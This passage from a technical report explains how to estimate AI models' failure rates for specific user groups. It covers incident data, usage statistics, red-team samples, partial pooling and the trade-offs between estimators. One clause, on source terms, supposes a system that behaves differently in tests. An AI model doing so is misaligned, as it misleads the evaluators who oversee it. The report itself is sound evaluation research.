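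For some groups, the most common harms may be the least visible. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children and notes that harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone can report. All of the records come through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none is a child's own account. Users also hide some uses. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of students and employees who use AI without permission, which may be common but seldom leads to a report.

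Trends in incident counts are no more reliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, points out that reports increase when AI gets more public attention, even if failures don't. Each incident may also get less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that growing underreporting is probably much the larger effect, but the counts can't confirm this judgement.

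Legal duties to report can help with some of this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious harm to health. When a developer knows about a failure that meets the legal definition, whether it gets reported should depend less on press interest. Regulators can also ask for technical details that no newspaper would have.

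But a developer can report only what it detects. If the developer in the two-group example learns of failures only through users' complaints and passes every one to a regulator, the regulator still gets 230 reports from one group and 46 from the other. Legally required data can also bring new distortions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that companies' disclosures increase when they invest more in detection, and that counts of notices under the EU's Digital Services Act may include the same incident several times. Reports would be much more useful for estimating rates if developers also had to disclose their detection methods and the number of interactions each group had.

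### What is known about real use

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of chatbot use. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories, and no person read them. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of use, while writing and information seeking each made up about 24%. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% over the whole period.

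These shares change quickly. Writing fell from 36% to 24% in a year, so an evaluator who weighted a pool with the 2024 figures would soon have given writing prompts 50% too much weight. The sample also leaves out people under 18, deleted conversations, logged-out users and banned accounts. Banned accounts may contain many adversarial prompts, so the published data may understate how common such prompts are.

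OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, including the share of each topic's messages that comes from each adult age group. For weighting, an evaluator needs the reverse, the share of each age group's messages on each topic. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$\Pr(\text{topic} \mid \text{age}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{age} \mid \text{topic})\, \Pr(\text{topic})}{\Pr(\text{age})}$$

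Suppose 5% of all messages are self-expression, and people aged 18 to 24 send half of those and 40% of all messages. Self-expression then makes up 0.5 × 5% / 0.4 = 6.25% of their use. This figure is approximate because the age data cover only users who have stated their age. According to its data dictionary, OpenAI also adds random noise to protect privacy, and figures based on small subsets of its 100,000 messages a month are less precise.

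Use also varies by country. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), creating and analysing images and other media accounts for 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. In France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* reports that people aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of messages in India.

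Independent evidence is harder to get. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different study with the same title, analyses conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan by users' self-reported age and gender. It calculates uncertainty by resampling whole users instead of individual messages, which is sensible because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

However, topic shares can't give the running example's target mix of ordinary, sensitive and adversarial prompts. None of the 24 categories is for attempts to get round the rules, and a message about self-harm could fall under health, personal reflection or fiction. If every topic in the pool contained the same proportions of the three prompt types, weighting by topic would leave the estimate at 11.5%. The missing adversarial share matters a lot, because raising it from 2% to 4%, with fewer ordinary prompts to match,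 would raise the group's failure rate from 2.3% to 2.9%.

For sensitive conversations there are some direct estimates. OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), gave these figures:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

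These are averages over all users, with no breakdown by age or country. They are also uncertain, because when cases are this rare, false alarms can be about as common as real ones. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. The user and message columns measure different things, and for suicide they use different criteria, since the user figure counts only explicit signs.

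The biggest gap in the usage data is for teenagers. Gizmodo contrasted the ChatGPT study with a finding by Common Sense Media, which researches children's media use, that about one in three teenagers use chatbots for social interaction and relationships. That figure is a share of teenagers, while the study's 1.9% is a share of adults' messages, so both could be right. Neither gives the share of teenagers' messages that concern relationships, which an evaluator would need.

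Controlled trials don't solve this problem. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial that gave some participants a daily conversation task, and the topics of their chats largely followed the tasks. The trial also found that casual conversation makes up a larger share of use among heavier users. Since a failure rate per interaction gives heavier users more weight, a survey that weights each person equally could get the mix of uses wrong.

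### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators who can sample real conversations don't have to describe the target mix, because the sample already reflects it. The deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues draw on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Across 60 combinations of model and failure type, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation did only about as well as assuming that each failure would be exactly as common as with the previous model. Its predictions were closer for 11 of 20 failure types, but not better on average. The simulation was more useful when failure rates had changed. Among the 11 types whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for eight. A developer who already knows a group's failure rate with the current model could therefore start from that rate and use simulation to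 look for large changes.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. Changing only the source of the conversations caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Failure rates also often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, which suggests using recent conversations.

A developer could run the same simulation on one group's conversations, but might see very few failures. GPT-5.4's self-harm failures occurred in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, or about 26 in a sample of 700,000. A group with 1% of the traffic and the same failure rate would have 0.26 failures on average, so most such samples would contain none. Special sampling methods for rare outputs can help.

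Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, then compared the failure rates with those in real use. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. That is too imprecise to show that one group's failure rate is twice another's, but good enough to tell common failures from very rare ones.

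WildChat's users agreed to make their conversations public, so sensitive subjects may be underrepresented. The conversations are also short, and about two-thirds of those in the sample have at most two user messages, while 3% are only a greeting. For failures connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, errors were about 37 times as large as for other failures. Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 of the prompts through 15 models from four companies, which no company could do with another's private logs.

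### Can a tester stand in for a user?

Some red-team data sets record testers' demographics, but these records don't guarantee valid split estimates for each user group. *STAR* (2024) describes a project with 1,614 hours of red-teaming and 1,622 hours of annotation, and reports participants' ethnicity, gender, age, religion and disability status. Black participants made up 24.3% and women 56.2%. All participants lived in the United States, so the data can't represent Muslim users in Indonesia, for example, however many Muslim participants there were.

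The 324 testers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an Anthropic study, were also all in the United States. Only 115 answered the demographic survey, and because it was anonymous, nobody can link testers' backgrounds to their attacks. About 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. The effective sample size formula, applied to the number of attacks per tester, gives an effective sample of at most about 77 testers. A group with 5% of the testers would have about 16 people, perhaps two or three of them prolific. Its failure rate would mostly reflect how good those few were at red-teaming.

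Researchers who build red-team data sets can be even less like ordinary users. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 of them. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students.

Even a representative panel of testers would not produce representative prompts, because testers are paid to make the system fail. A 70-year-old tester who spends an hour trying to extract dangerous medical advice is doing something few 70-year-old users do. Knowing the tester's age would help only if older people phrase such requests differently enough to change how often the system fails.

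A better design gives testers from different groups the same everyday tasks, has each person write one prompt per task in their own words, and keeps every reply. Differences in failure rates between groups would then come mainly from how people write, which is one source of residual group difference. Testers can also judge replies to real users' prompts without having to imitate those users.

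## How does partial pooling share information between groups and data sources?

An evaluator with a large pool and a small anchor sample has two estimates of the target group's failure rate. The anchor sample's estimate is noisy, and the weighted estimate from the pool misses any group difference that remains after weighting. Partial pooling combines the two estimates and relies more on the group's own data when there is more of it.

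### The shrinkage formula

Write $z_g$ for the group's own estimate, $\sigma_g^2$ for its sampling variance, and $m_g$ for a prediction made without the group's own sample, such as the weighted estimate. With weight *b* on the group's own estimate, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{r}_g = b\, z_g + (1-b)\, m_g$$

Suppose the predictions are right on average over many groups, and the true rates scatter around them with variance *A*. The error then has two parts: *b* times the sampling error, and 1 − *b* times the distance between the prediction and the true rate. These are unrelated, so the mean squared error is

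$$b^2 \sigma_g^2 + (1-b)^2 A$$

It is lowest where $b\,\sigma_g^2 = (1-b)A$, which gives

$$b = \frac{A}{A + \sigma_g^2}$$

At this weight the mean squared error is $A\sigma_g^2/(A+\sigma_g^2)$, which is lower than both $A$, the error of the prediction alone, and $\sigma_g^2$, the error of the group's own estimate. Statisticians call the movement towards the prediction shrinkage.

In the running example, every group has so far had the same failure rate in each context. Now suppose the groups differ, and their true rates vary around the weighted estimates with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, so *A* is 1 percentage point squared. Two groups each have a prediction of 2.3% and an observed failure share of 5%, but one has ten times as many interactions.

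| Failures in the group's own sample | Own estimate | Sampling variance (points squared) | Weight on own estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 60 | 5% | 7.9 | 0.11 | 2.6% |
| 30 in 600 | 5% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 3.8% |

The variances in the table are calculated from each group's own failure share, for instance 0.05 × 0.95 / 60. This common shortcut works badly when failures are rare. A sample with no failures has an estimated variance of zero, so the formula gives that sample all the weight and returns 0%. If the true rate and the prediction are both 2.3%, a quarter of samples of 60 contain no failures, and the partially pooled estimate averages about 1.8%.

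Computing the variance from the prediction instead, as 0.023 × 0.977 / 60, removes this bias. The weights become 0.21 and 0.73, and the two estimates become 2.9% and 4.3%. Herlihy and colleagues address the bias differently, by estimating one variance per record from all the groups together and dividing it by each group's size. With the prediction-based weight, the typical error for a sample of 60 is 0.9 points, compared with 1.9 for the sample alone and 1 for the prediction alone.

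The evaluator rarely knows *A* and has to estimate it from many groups. The squared distance between a group's own estimate and its prediction averages $A + \sigma_g^2$, so subtracting the sampling variance leaves *A*. With *G* groups,

$$\hat{A} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_g \left[(z_g - m_g)^2 - \sigma_g^2\right]\right)$$

This approach is called empirical Bayes. In Bayesian terms, the predictions and *A* describe what the evaluator expects before seeing a group's data, and here that expectation comes from the other groups. The approach needs a fair number of groups to estimate *A* reliably. With 20 groups of 60 interactions each, the squared distances should average about 4.7 points squared, of which 3.7 is noise. About one time in four, the average falls below 3.7 by chance, so the estimate of *A* is zero and every group gets its prediction.

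The formula minimises error on average over groups, and it can make a particular group's estimate worse. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the exact condition. If the group's true rate lies a distance *d* from the prediction, shrinkage reduces its error only when

$$(1-b)^2 d^2 < (1-b^2)\,\sigma_g^2$$

In the example, this holds for a group with 60 interactions if its true rate is below about 6%. With 600 interactions the limit is about 4.4%, because the group's own estimate is already fairly precise and the prediction improves it less.

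### From James and Stein to small areas

It used to seem obvious that the best estimate of each group's average was the average of its own data. In 1956 Charles Stein proved otherwise for three or more groups, and in 1961 Willard James and Stein published an estimator with lower total squared error whatever the true values are, assuming bell-shaped noise. With equal sampling variances and a fixed prediction *m*, it is

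$$\hat{r}_g = m + \left(1 - \frac{(G-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_h (z_h - m)^2}\right)(z_g - m)$$

The sum in the denominator has mean $G(A+\sigma^2)$, so with many groups the bracket is close to $A/(A+\sigma^2)$, the same weight as before. The guarantee covers only the total over all groups, so an individual group's estimate may still get worse.

The James–Stein formula moves every group's estimate the same fraction of the way toward a common value, which makes little sense when one group has 6 records and another has 600. A later version allows unequal variances but still uses one fraction for all groups. Khodak and colleagues found that it often did worse than the pooled estimate when samples were very small.

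Robert Fay and Roger Herriot dealt with unequal sizes in 1979, when they estimated incomes in small places from census data. They used regression to predict each place's income from known facts about it, then shrank the place's own estimate towards that prediction, moving less precise estimates further. Their model became the standard one in small area estimation, the branch of survey statistics for surveys that are large overall but have few respondents in each place. An evaluator can use it unchanged by treating user groups as places.

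### Terms for context, group and source

So far each group has had one estimate and one prediction. A hierarchical model works with the individual records instead, and can separate several reasons why failure rates differ. A simple version for records from group *g* and source *s* in context *x* is

$$\log \frac{f_{g,s}(x)}{1 - f_{g,s}(x)} = \mu + \alpha_x + \beta_g + \gamma_s$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of failure, which keeps every fitted rate between 0 and 1. The context term $\alpha_x$ accounts for adversarial prompts failing more often than ordinary ones. The group term $\beta_g$ is the remaining difference between groups, and the source term $\gamma_s$ covers effects such as a strict grader or a system that behaves differently in tests. The model treats the group terms as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its variance, which corresponds to *A*.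 A group with few records therefore gets a term near zero. The source terms work the same way, with their own variance.

The context terms account for prompt type, which removes the gap described in the first section. Two identical groups there appeared to have failure rates of 19.6% and 3.45% because one had only red-team records and the other only benchmark records. Shrinking those two figures towards each other without accounting for prompt type would have left both too high.

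But if the first group did fail more often, the model couldn't separate the group's effect from the red-team set's, since neither appears without the other. It would divide the difference between them according to the two variances. Separating the effects requires some sources that contain records from several groups.

A source term also assumes that a source multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in every context. If red-teamers try up to ten phrasings and submit a failure when they find one, they multiply the odds by about 10 for ordinary prompts and 80 for adversarial ones. One term can't correct for both, so the evaluator would need a term for each combination of source and context.

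The fitted rates still have to be combined into one figure for the target group. Multilevel regression with poststratification does this by averaging them over the target mix:

$$\hat{r}_g = \sum_x p_g(x)\, \hat{f}_g(x)$$

Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little described the method in their 1997 paper *Poststratification into Many Categories Using Hierarchical Logistic Regression*. It uses a failure rate fitted for the group in each context, whereas the earlier poststratified estimate used everyone's failure share. It therefore combines weighting with partial pooling.

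Suppose that, estimated from the target group's own records alone, its odds of failure are twice other people's in every context. With only 60 such records, the model might shrink that factor to 1.2.

| Prompt type | Target group's use | Everyone's failure rate | Rate with doubled odds | Rate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 1% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Sensitive | 18% | 5% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
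| Adversarial | 2% | 30% | 46% | 34% |
| **Averaged over the target mix** | | **2.3%** | **4.2%** | **2.7%** |

The evaluator also has to choose a source term for these fitted rates. It should be the term for real use, which the evaluator can estimate from an anchor sample. If every source is a test, evaluators usually set the term to zero, which assumes that real use resembles an average test.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues follow the same two steps in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). They divide a language model's tasks into domains such as law and coding, and each domain into subdomains such as Python and C++. Results in one subdomain inform estimates for others in the same domain, but not in other domains. They then weight the estimates by the target mix, which they call the operational profile, a software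 engineering term for how often users bring each kind of task. They point to OpenAI's data on ChatGPT use as a source for it.

They measure reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. In the running example, a failure rate of 2.3% means a run of 30 interactions is free of failures only about half the time. The calculation assumes every task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't apply to long conversations or to agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

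Their method also runs the calculation under a set of starting assumptions and reports the range of results. An evaluator could do something similar with *A*. If *A* could be anything from 0.5 to 2 points squared, then in the first table's calculation 3 failures in 60 give an estimate between 2.5% and 2.8%, and 30 in 600 give one between 3.3% and 4.2%. The range is wider for the larger sample because its estimate depends more on *A*.

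Weighting by domain clearly improves on averaging benchmark scores but, like weighting by topic, it doesn't correct for unusually hard prompts within a subdomain.

### Four tests of partial pooling

Four studies compared partial pooling with split estimates. Each treated a large data set as the truth, drew small random samples from it, and measured how close the estimates from those samples came to the values in the full data set.

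Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, studied medical models that give each patient a risk score. They fitted a second model that describes how the scores vary with a patient's demographic group, true outcome and other characteristics, and used it to compute each group's error rates. In one test they simulated five million people whose heart-disease risks resembled those of the US population, and drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000. In all six versions of this test, at least one of their models gave more accurate estimates than splitting the sample, with the largest gains for the smallest groups. They saw a similar pattern in samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions of diabetes patients.

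"At least one" is a generous standard, since an evaluator wouldn't know which model to choose. When the scores depended on combinations of traits, such as race and age together, a simple model that only added up separate effects did much worse than the split estimates, even for some large groups. Miller and colleagues suggest checking how well each model predicts held-out scores and using the split estimate if the model predicts them badly. In the simulation, this check identified the cases where the simple model went wrong.

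Herlihy and colleagues use the same hospital data but model the error rate itself. They fit a regression with a term for each race, age band and gender, a term for each of their 32 combinations, and seven other features, such as the number of recent hospital visits. A penalty pulls all the terms towards zero. With no penalty, the regression reproduces the split estimates, and with a very large one, it gives every group the same value. The researchers choose the size of the penalty by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

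They compared five methods on six performance measures, using 20 samples of 5,000 patients. The penalised regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were all much more accurate than split estimates, especially for groups of 25 patients or fewer. These three differed little from each other, so whether to shrink mattered more than which formula to use. The method of Miller and colleagues did worse than all three, but the version tested left out the terms for combinations of traits, which had sometimes been essential in the earlier study.

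Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, applied empirical Bayes to language models. They estimated the accuracy of four small open models on each topic or task within a dozen sets of multiple-choice questions, repeating the sampling 1,000 times. They predicted each accuracy with a regression on the models' confidence, the text of the questions and other features. On average, the empirical Bayes estimates had a mean squared error 30% lower than the split estimates and 20% lower than the regression alone. Those figures correspond to reductions of roughly 16% and 11% in root mean squared error, which is measured in percentage points of accuracy.

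In a further test, every subgroup had the same number of questions. The figures are medians across the data sets, scaled so that the split estimate's squared error is 1.

| Questions per subgroup | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The regression becomes less accurate than the split estimates as samples grow, because its bias stays the same while the split estimates improve. Empirical Bayes avoids this by giving the split estimates more weight as they improve.

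Empirical Bayes was not always the most accurate method. On the written-answer tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, its squared error was 60% higher than the split estimate's. Most BIG-bench subgroups are large, so the split estimates were already precise, and the regression's error was nearly 20 times theirs. The formula should have given the regression almost no weight, but evidently gave it slightly too much. Empirical Bayes also had higher error than the regression on two tabular data sets with fewer than ten subgroups each, which Fogliato and colleagues suggest may be too few to estimate *A* well.

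The fourth study, by Khodak and colleagues, introduced SureMap. Its model gives each group the sum of an effect shared by everyone, effects for its sex, age and race, and effects for their combinations. To decide how far to shrink each kind of effect, it uses a formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate. For the simple two-part estimate at the start of this section, the formula is

$$(1-b)^2 (z_g - m_g)^2 + 2b\,\sigma_g^2 - \sigma_g^2$$

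On average this equals the true mean squared error, and it depends only on quantities the evaluator knows. SureMap can therefore choose the amount of shrinkage without setting aside any data for testing.

In tests with a single client, SureMap clearly beat split estimates, pooling, James–Stein and Herlihy and colleagues' regression on two data sets, one of hospital patients and one of a language model's guesses at people's incomes from census records. On a third data set, of speech recognition errors, it did about as well as James–Stein. Most of the benefit came from the shared effect and the effects of single traits, while terms for pairs of traits added little or nothing.

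SureMap can also combine results from several clients who use the same AI system on different people, so it is relevant to evaluators with several data sources. Each client shares only its group averages and counts. SureMap estimates a typical value for each group from all the clients, then adjusts it to each client's data. In one test, the clients were 50 US states and territories, and the system was an income model trained on data from California. With a tenth of the data, SureMap had about half the error of the split estimates in a typical state and did worse in only two.

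In a speech recognition experiment with 20 clients, errors fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for every client. The researchers made the clients more alike by assigning about half of the recordings at random, but the method still outperformed the others when they changed that share. Combining data helped with as few as two clients.

These studies are good evidence for partial pooling when small samples are the only problem. All their samples were random draws, so they don't test it on unrepresentative data. Most of the error rates they measured were also much higher than 2.3%, so problems from samples with no failures would have come up less often.

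### Better predictions to shrink towards

Recent work suggests that the quality of the prediction can matter more than the pooling. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, using about 27 labelled questions for each. Shrinking the estimates for all the task types towards their common average barely improved on the split estimates. But the researchers also knew how often earlier models had answered each question correctly. They could use this measure of difficulty to correct each split estimate when its sampled questions happened to be unusually easy or hard, and to predict the accuracy for a whole task type from its average difficulty.

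| Estimate of phi-4's accuracy on each task type | Root mean squared error (points) |
|---|---|
| Split estimate | 8.2 |
| Split estimate corrected for difficulty | 7.4 |
| Split estimate shrunk towards the difficulty-based prediction | 6.7 |
| Corrected estimate shrunk towards the prediction | 6.1 |
| The same, with shared terms for the five benchmarks | 5.9 |

In the shrinkage formula, *A* is large when accuracy varies a lot between task types, and each type's own estimate then keeps most of the weight. This is why plain pooling helped so little here. A good prediction accounts for much of that variation, which makes *A* smaller, so the evaluator can gain more from shrinking.

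Kawano and colleagues also used PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, to estimate user satisfaction for 63 combinations of language model and conversation type. The best method reduced the typical error from 2.5 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. It used scores from a cheap AI judge, among other information. These scores correlated only 0.40 with users' ratings of individual replies, but the correlation between the averages for the 63 combinations was 0.93. A judge too unreliable to label single replies can therefore still help predict how groups compare.

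An evaluator without the true values can choose between these methods by comparing each one's estimates with held-out data. Those data are noisy too, which in the PRISM test made the chosen method's error look four times as large as it was. Kawano and colleagues derive a correction that brought the reported error within about 7% of the real one.

None of this replaces random sampling. In another PRISM experiment, the researchers made replies that users had rejected about twice as likely to enter the sample. Increasing the sample size left the resulting bias about the same, and the same would happen with a pool that depends on complaints. The researchers recommend that evaluators start from a random sample whenever they can.

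Partial pooling can also help decide when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that pools results across a task's questions and stops testing once the estimate is precise enough. In nine trial evaluations, it would have cut the number of test runs by 57% to 97% and changed scores by an average of only 0.6 points. The precision target was an interval 5 points wide, which is reasonable for a benchmark score but far too wide for a failure rate of 2.3%. Pilditch warns that coarse groupings reach the target sooner but may hide differences in performance.

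### Can shrinkage hide a badly served group?

The main objection to partial pooling is that it makes groups look more alike than they are. The formula allows an exact calculation. If true rates have a standard deviation of 1 point around a shared prediction of 2.3%, the estimates have these standard deviations:

| Interactions per group | True rates | Split estimates | Partially pooled estimates |
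|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 point | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 600 | 1 point | 1.2 points | 0.85 points |

Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards less disparity and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. The same bias appears in Herlihy and colleagues' analysis of five commercial speech-recognition systems. Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and the regression moved both towards the middle. It moved them further when the researchers counted the 105 speakers instead of treating their 4,282 recordings as independent. Miller and colleagues note that partially pooled estimates are correlated with one another, which complicates measuring the gap between two groups.

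The smallest groups move furthest, and these may be the minorities that an audit is meant to protect. Suppose a group in the running example has a true failure rate of 8% but only 60 interactions, and the evaluator gives them a weight of 0.21. The partially pooled estimate averages 3.5%. If a developer restricts the product for any group with an estimate above 5%, the choice of estimate matters enormously:

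| Group's true failure rate | Split estimate is above 5% | Partially pooled estimate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 5% of the time | Almost never |
| 8% | 72% of the time | 2% of the time |

Defenders of shrinkage can reply that the table's second row breaks the model's assumptions. With *A* at one point squared, a rate of 8% is nearly six standard deviations from the prediction, so such a group should hardly ever exist. If one of 20 groups did have a rate of 8%, it would raise the estimate of *A* to about 2.6. That group's own estimate would then average 4.6%, which is better but still below the threshold, and the other 19 estimates would become noisier.

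Medical statisticians face the same problem when a drug works in some types of patient and not in others. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes two modified hierarchical models. One reduces borrowing when the groups' results differ widely, and the other sorts groups into clusters with similar results and borrows only within a cluster. Both should pull an outlier's estimate toward the other groups less than a model with a single bell curve would. When failures are rare, though, groups would be hard to sort reliably, because two groups with the same failure rate can easily have one failure in 60 and three in 60.

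Split estimates exaggerate disparities, as the table of standard deviations shows, so auditors may pursue differences that are only noise. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) lists the tendency to over-interpret extreme results among the difficulties with subgroup analysis, and notes that regulators' guidance on clinical trials now proposes shrinkage. Split estimates can also miss harm, because a very small sample often contains no failures.

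Khodak and colleagues advise users to look at confidence intervals as well as the estimates. This is sensible, but an interval from the same model relies on the same assumption about *A*. For the group at 8%, a typical 95% interval would run from about 1.8% to 5.2%, which excludes 8%. Checks on held-out data can also miss a poor estimate for one group if they combine all the groups into one score. The score that Kawano and colleagues used for PRISM weights each combination by its share of traffic, so a method could do badly for a small group and still get the best score. Checking the fit separately for each group, as Miller and colleagues do, is safer where there are enough records.

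A better prediction addresses the cause more directly. If the AI fails more often for a group because its members write in Swahili, a prediction that accounts for language will already be high, so shrinking the group's estimate towards it will hide much less of the higher failure rate. But this works only for causes that the evaluator has recorded.

An estimate can also use information from other groups without being moved towards their failure rates. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) uses labels from other groups or tasks only to learn how an AI judge's scores relate to human labels. It then applies the recalibrated judge to all of the target group's records and corrects the result with the group's own human labels. If the judge behaves differently for this group, the estimate becomes less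 precise but isn't pulled towards the other groups' rates.

Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this method improves on the existing method for single groups only if the relationship between the judge's scores and human labels is curved, because recalibrating along a straight line adds nothing. The method also needs some human labels from every group, and a group with six labelled records would still have a very uncertain estimate.

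Partial pooling is a good choice for an evaluator who wants the lowest average error across many groups, but one looking for the worst-served group should also examine the raw counts. In the running example, a group with a true failure rate of 2.3% would have five or more failures in 60 interactions about 1% of the time, compared with 53% of the time for a group with a true rate of 8%. Such a count is a reason to collect more data from the group, even if its partially pooled estimate looks acceptable. If 20 groups all had a true rate of 2.3%, though, at least one would reach five failures by chance about one time in five.

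## When is the weighted estimate more accurate than the pooled or split one?

With 60 interactions in the anchor sample, the weighted estimate in the running example is more accurate than the split one when the target group's true failure rate is between about 1% and 5.1%. Outside that range, the group differs so much from the people in the pool that 60 of its own interactions give a better estimate. The pooled estimate has a bias of 9.2 points, so it is more accurate than the other two only by chance.

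### Comparing the errors

Most calculations so far have assumed that the target group fails as often as other people in the same context. Let *d* be the error in that assumption, averaged over the target mix, and let *D* be the error from the pool's mix of contexts:

$$d = r_g - \sum_x p_g(x) f(x), \qquad D = \sum_x [q(x) - p_g(x)]\, f(x)$$

On average, the pooled estimate is off by *D* − *d* and the weighted estimate by −*d*. The split estimate here is the failure share in the anchor sample, which the evaluator keeps separate from the pool, so it has no bias. Write $V_p$ and $V_w$ for the variances of the pooled and weighted estimates, and *n* for the number of interactions in the anchor sample. The mean squared errors are then

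$$\text{pooled: } (D-d)^2 + V_p \qquad \text{weighted: } d^2 + V_w \qquad \text{split: } \frac{r_g(1-r_g)}{n}$$

Weighting beats pooling when

$$D^2 - 2Dd > V_w - V_p$$

If *d* is zero, the weighted estimate is more accurate than the pooled one when weighting removes more squared bias than it adds variance. In the running example, weighting also reduces the variance. The standard error falls from 0.65 points to 0.33 because weighting reduces the influence of adversarial prompts, whose outcomes vary the most. The pooled estimate would be closer only if the group's true failure rate were above about 6.9%, because the surplus of adversarial prompts would then happen to offset the group's higher failure rate.

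Pooling is more likely to beat weighting when the pool is small and already resembles the group's use. Suppose the evaluator has a random sample of all users' conversations, of which 85% are ordinary, 14% sensitive and 1% adversarial. The pooled estimate averages 1.85%, only 0.45 points below the group's true rate of 2.3%. Weighting removes this bias but doubles the influence of the adversarial records, and a sample of 300 contains about three of them. At that size, the root mean squared error is 0.9 points for pooling and 1.0 for weighting. Weighting is more accurate above about 610 records, and at 3,000 the error is 0.5 points for pooling and 0.3 for weighting. Khodak and colleagues similarly found that pooling beat split estimates only when there was very little data.

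Weighting beats splitting when

$$d^2 + V_w < \frac{r_g(1-r_g)}{n}$$

For a group with a true rate of 5.1%, *d* is 2.8 points. With 60 interactions, the left side is 7.9 points squared and the right side is 8.1, so the weighted and split estimates are about equally accurate. The next table gives the sample size at which the split estimate becomes more accurate than the weighted one, for groups with different true rates.

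| Group's true failure rate | Residual group difference (points) | Weighted estimate's root mean squared error (points) | Splitting wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | −1.0 | 1.05 | 120 interactions |
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.33 | 2,070 |
| 2.8% | +0.5 | 0.60 | 760 |
| 3.3% | +1.0 | 1.05 | 290 |
| 4.3% | +2.0 | 2.03 | 100 |
| 8.0% | +5.7 | 5.71 | 23 |

A residual difference of only half a point reduces the break-even sample from 2,070 interactions to 760. The split estimate also needs fewer interactions to break even when a group fails less often than the pool suggests, because rarer failures make it less noisy. A bigger pool would hardly change the break-even point. At a true rate of 3.3%, unlimited pool records would raise it only from 290 interactions to 320.

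With 60 interactions, weighting is more accurate than splitting until the true rate reaches 5.1%, which is 2.2 times what the pool implies. In the sensitivity analysis, Gemma's group difference was a factor of about 1.5 and OLMo's testing effect a factor of about 2. Either effect alone would leave weighting more accurate, but together they would make splitting more accurate. With 400 interactions, the limit drops to a true rate of 3.1%, or a factor of 1.35, and either effect alone would make splitting more accurate.

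### Mixing the two estimates

The evaluator doesn't have to choose one estimate. If the split estimate gets a weight of *b* and the weighted estimate the rest, the mean squared error is lowest at

$$b = \frac{d^2 + V_w}{d^2 + V_w + V_s}$$

where $V_s$ is the split estimate's variance. This is the shrinkage formula from partial pooling, with the group's own squared difference in place of the average over many groups.

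At a true rate of 3.3% and 60 interactions, the best combination of the weighted and split estimates puts 17% of the weight on the split one. Its root mean squared error is 0.96 points, slightly lower than the weighted estimate's 1.05 and well below the split estimate's 2.3. Combining them helps most at the break-even point, a true rate of 5.1%, where the two estimates are equally accurate. Each gets about half the weight there, and the error drops from 2.8 points to 2.0.

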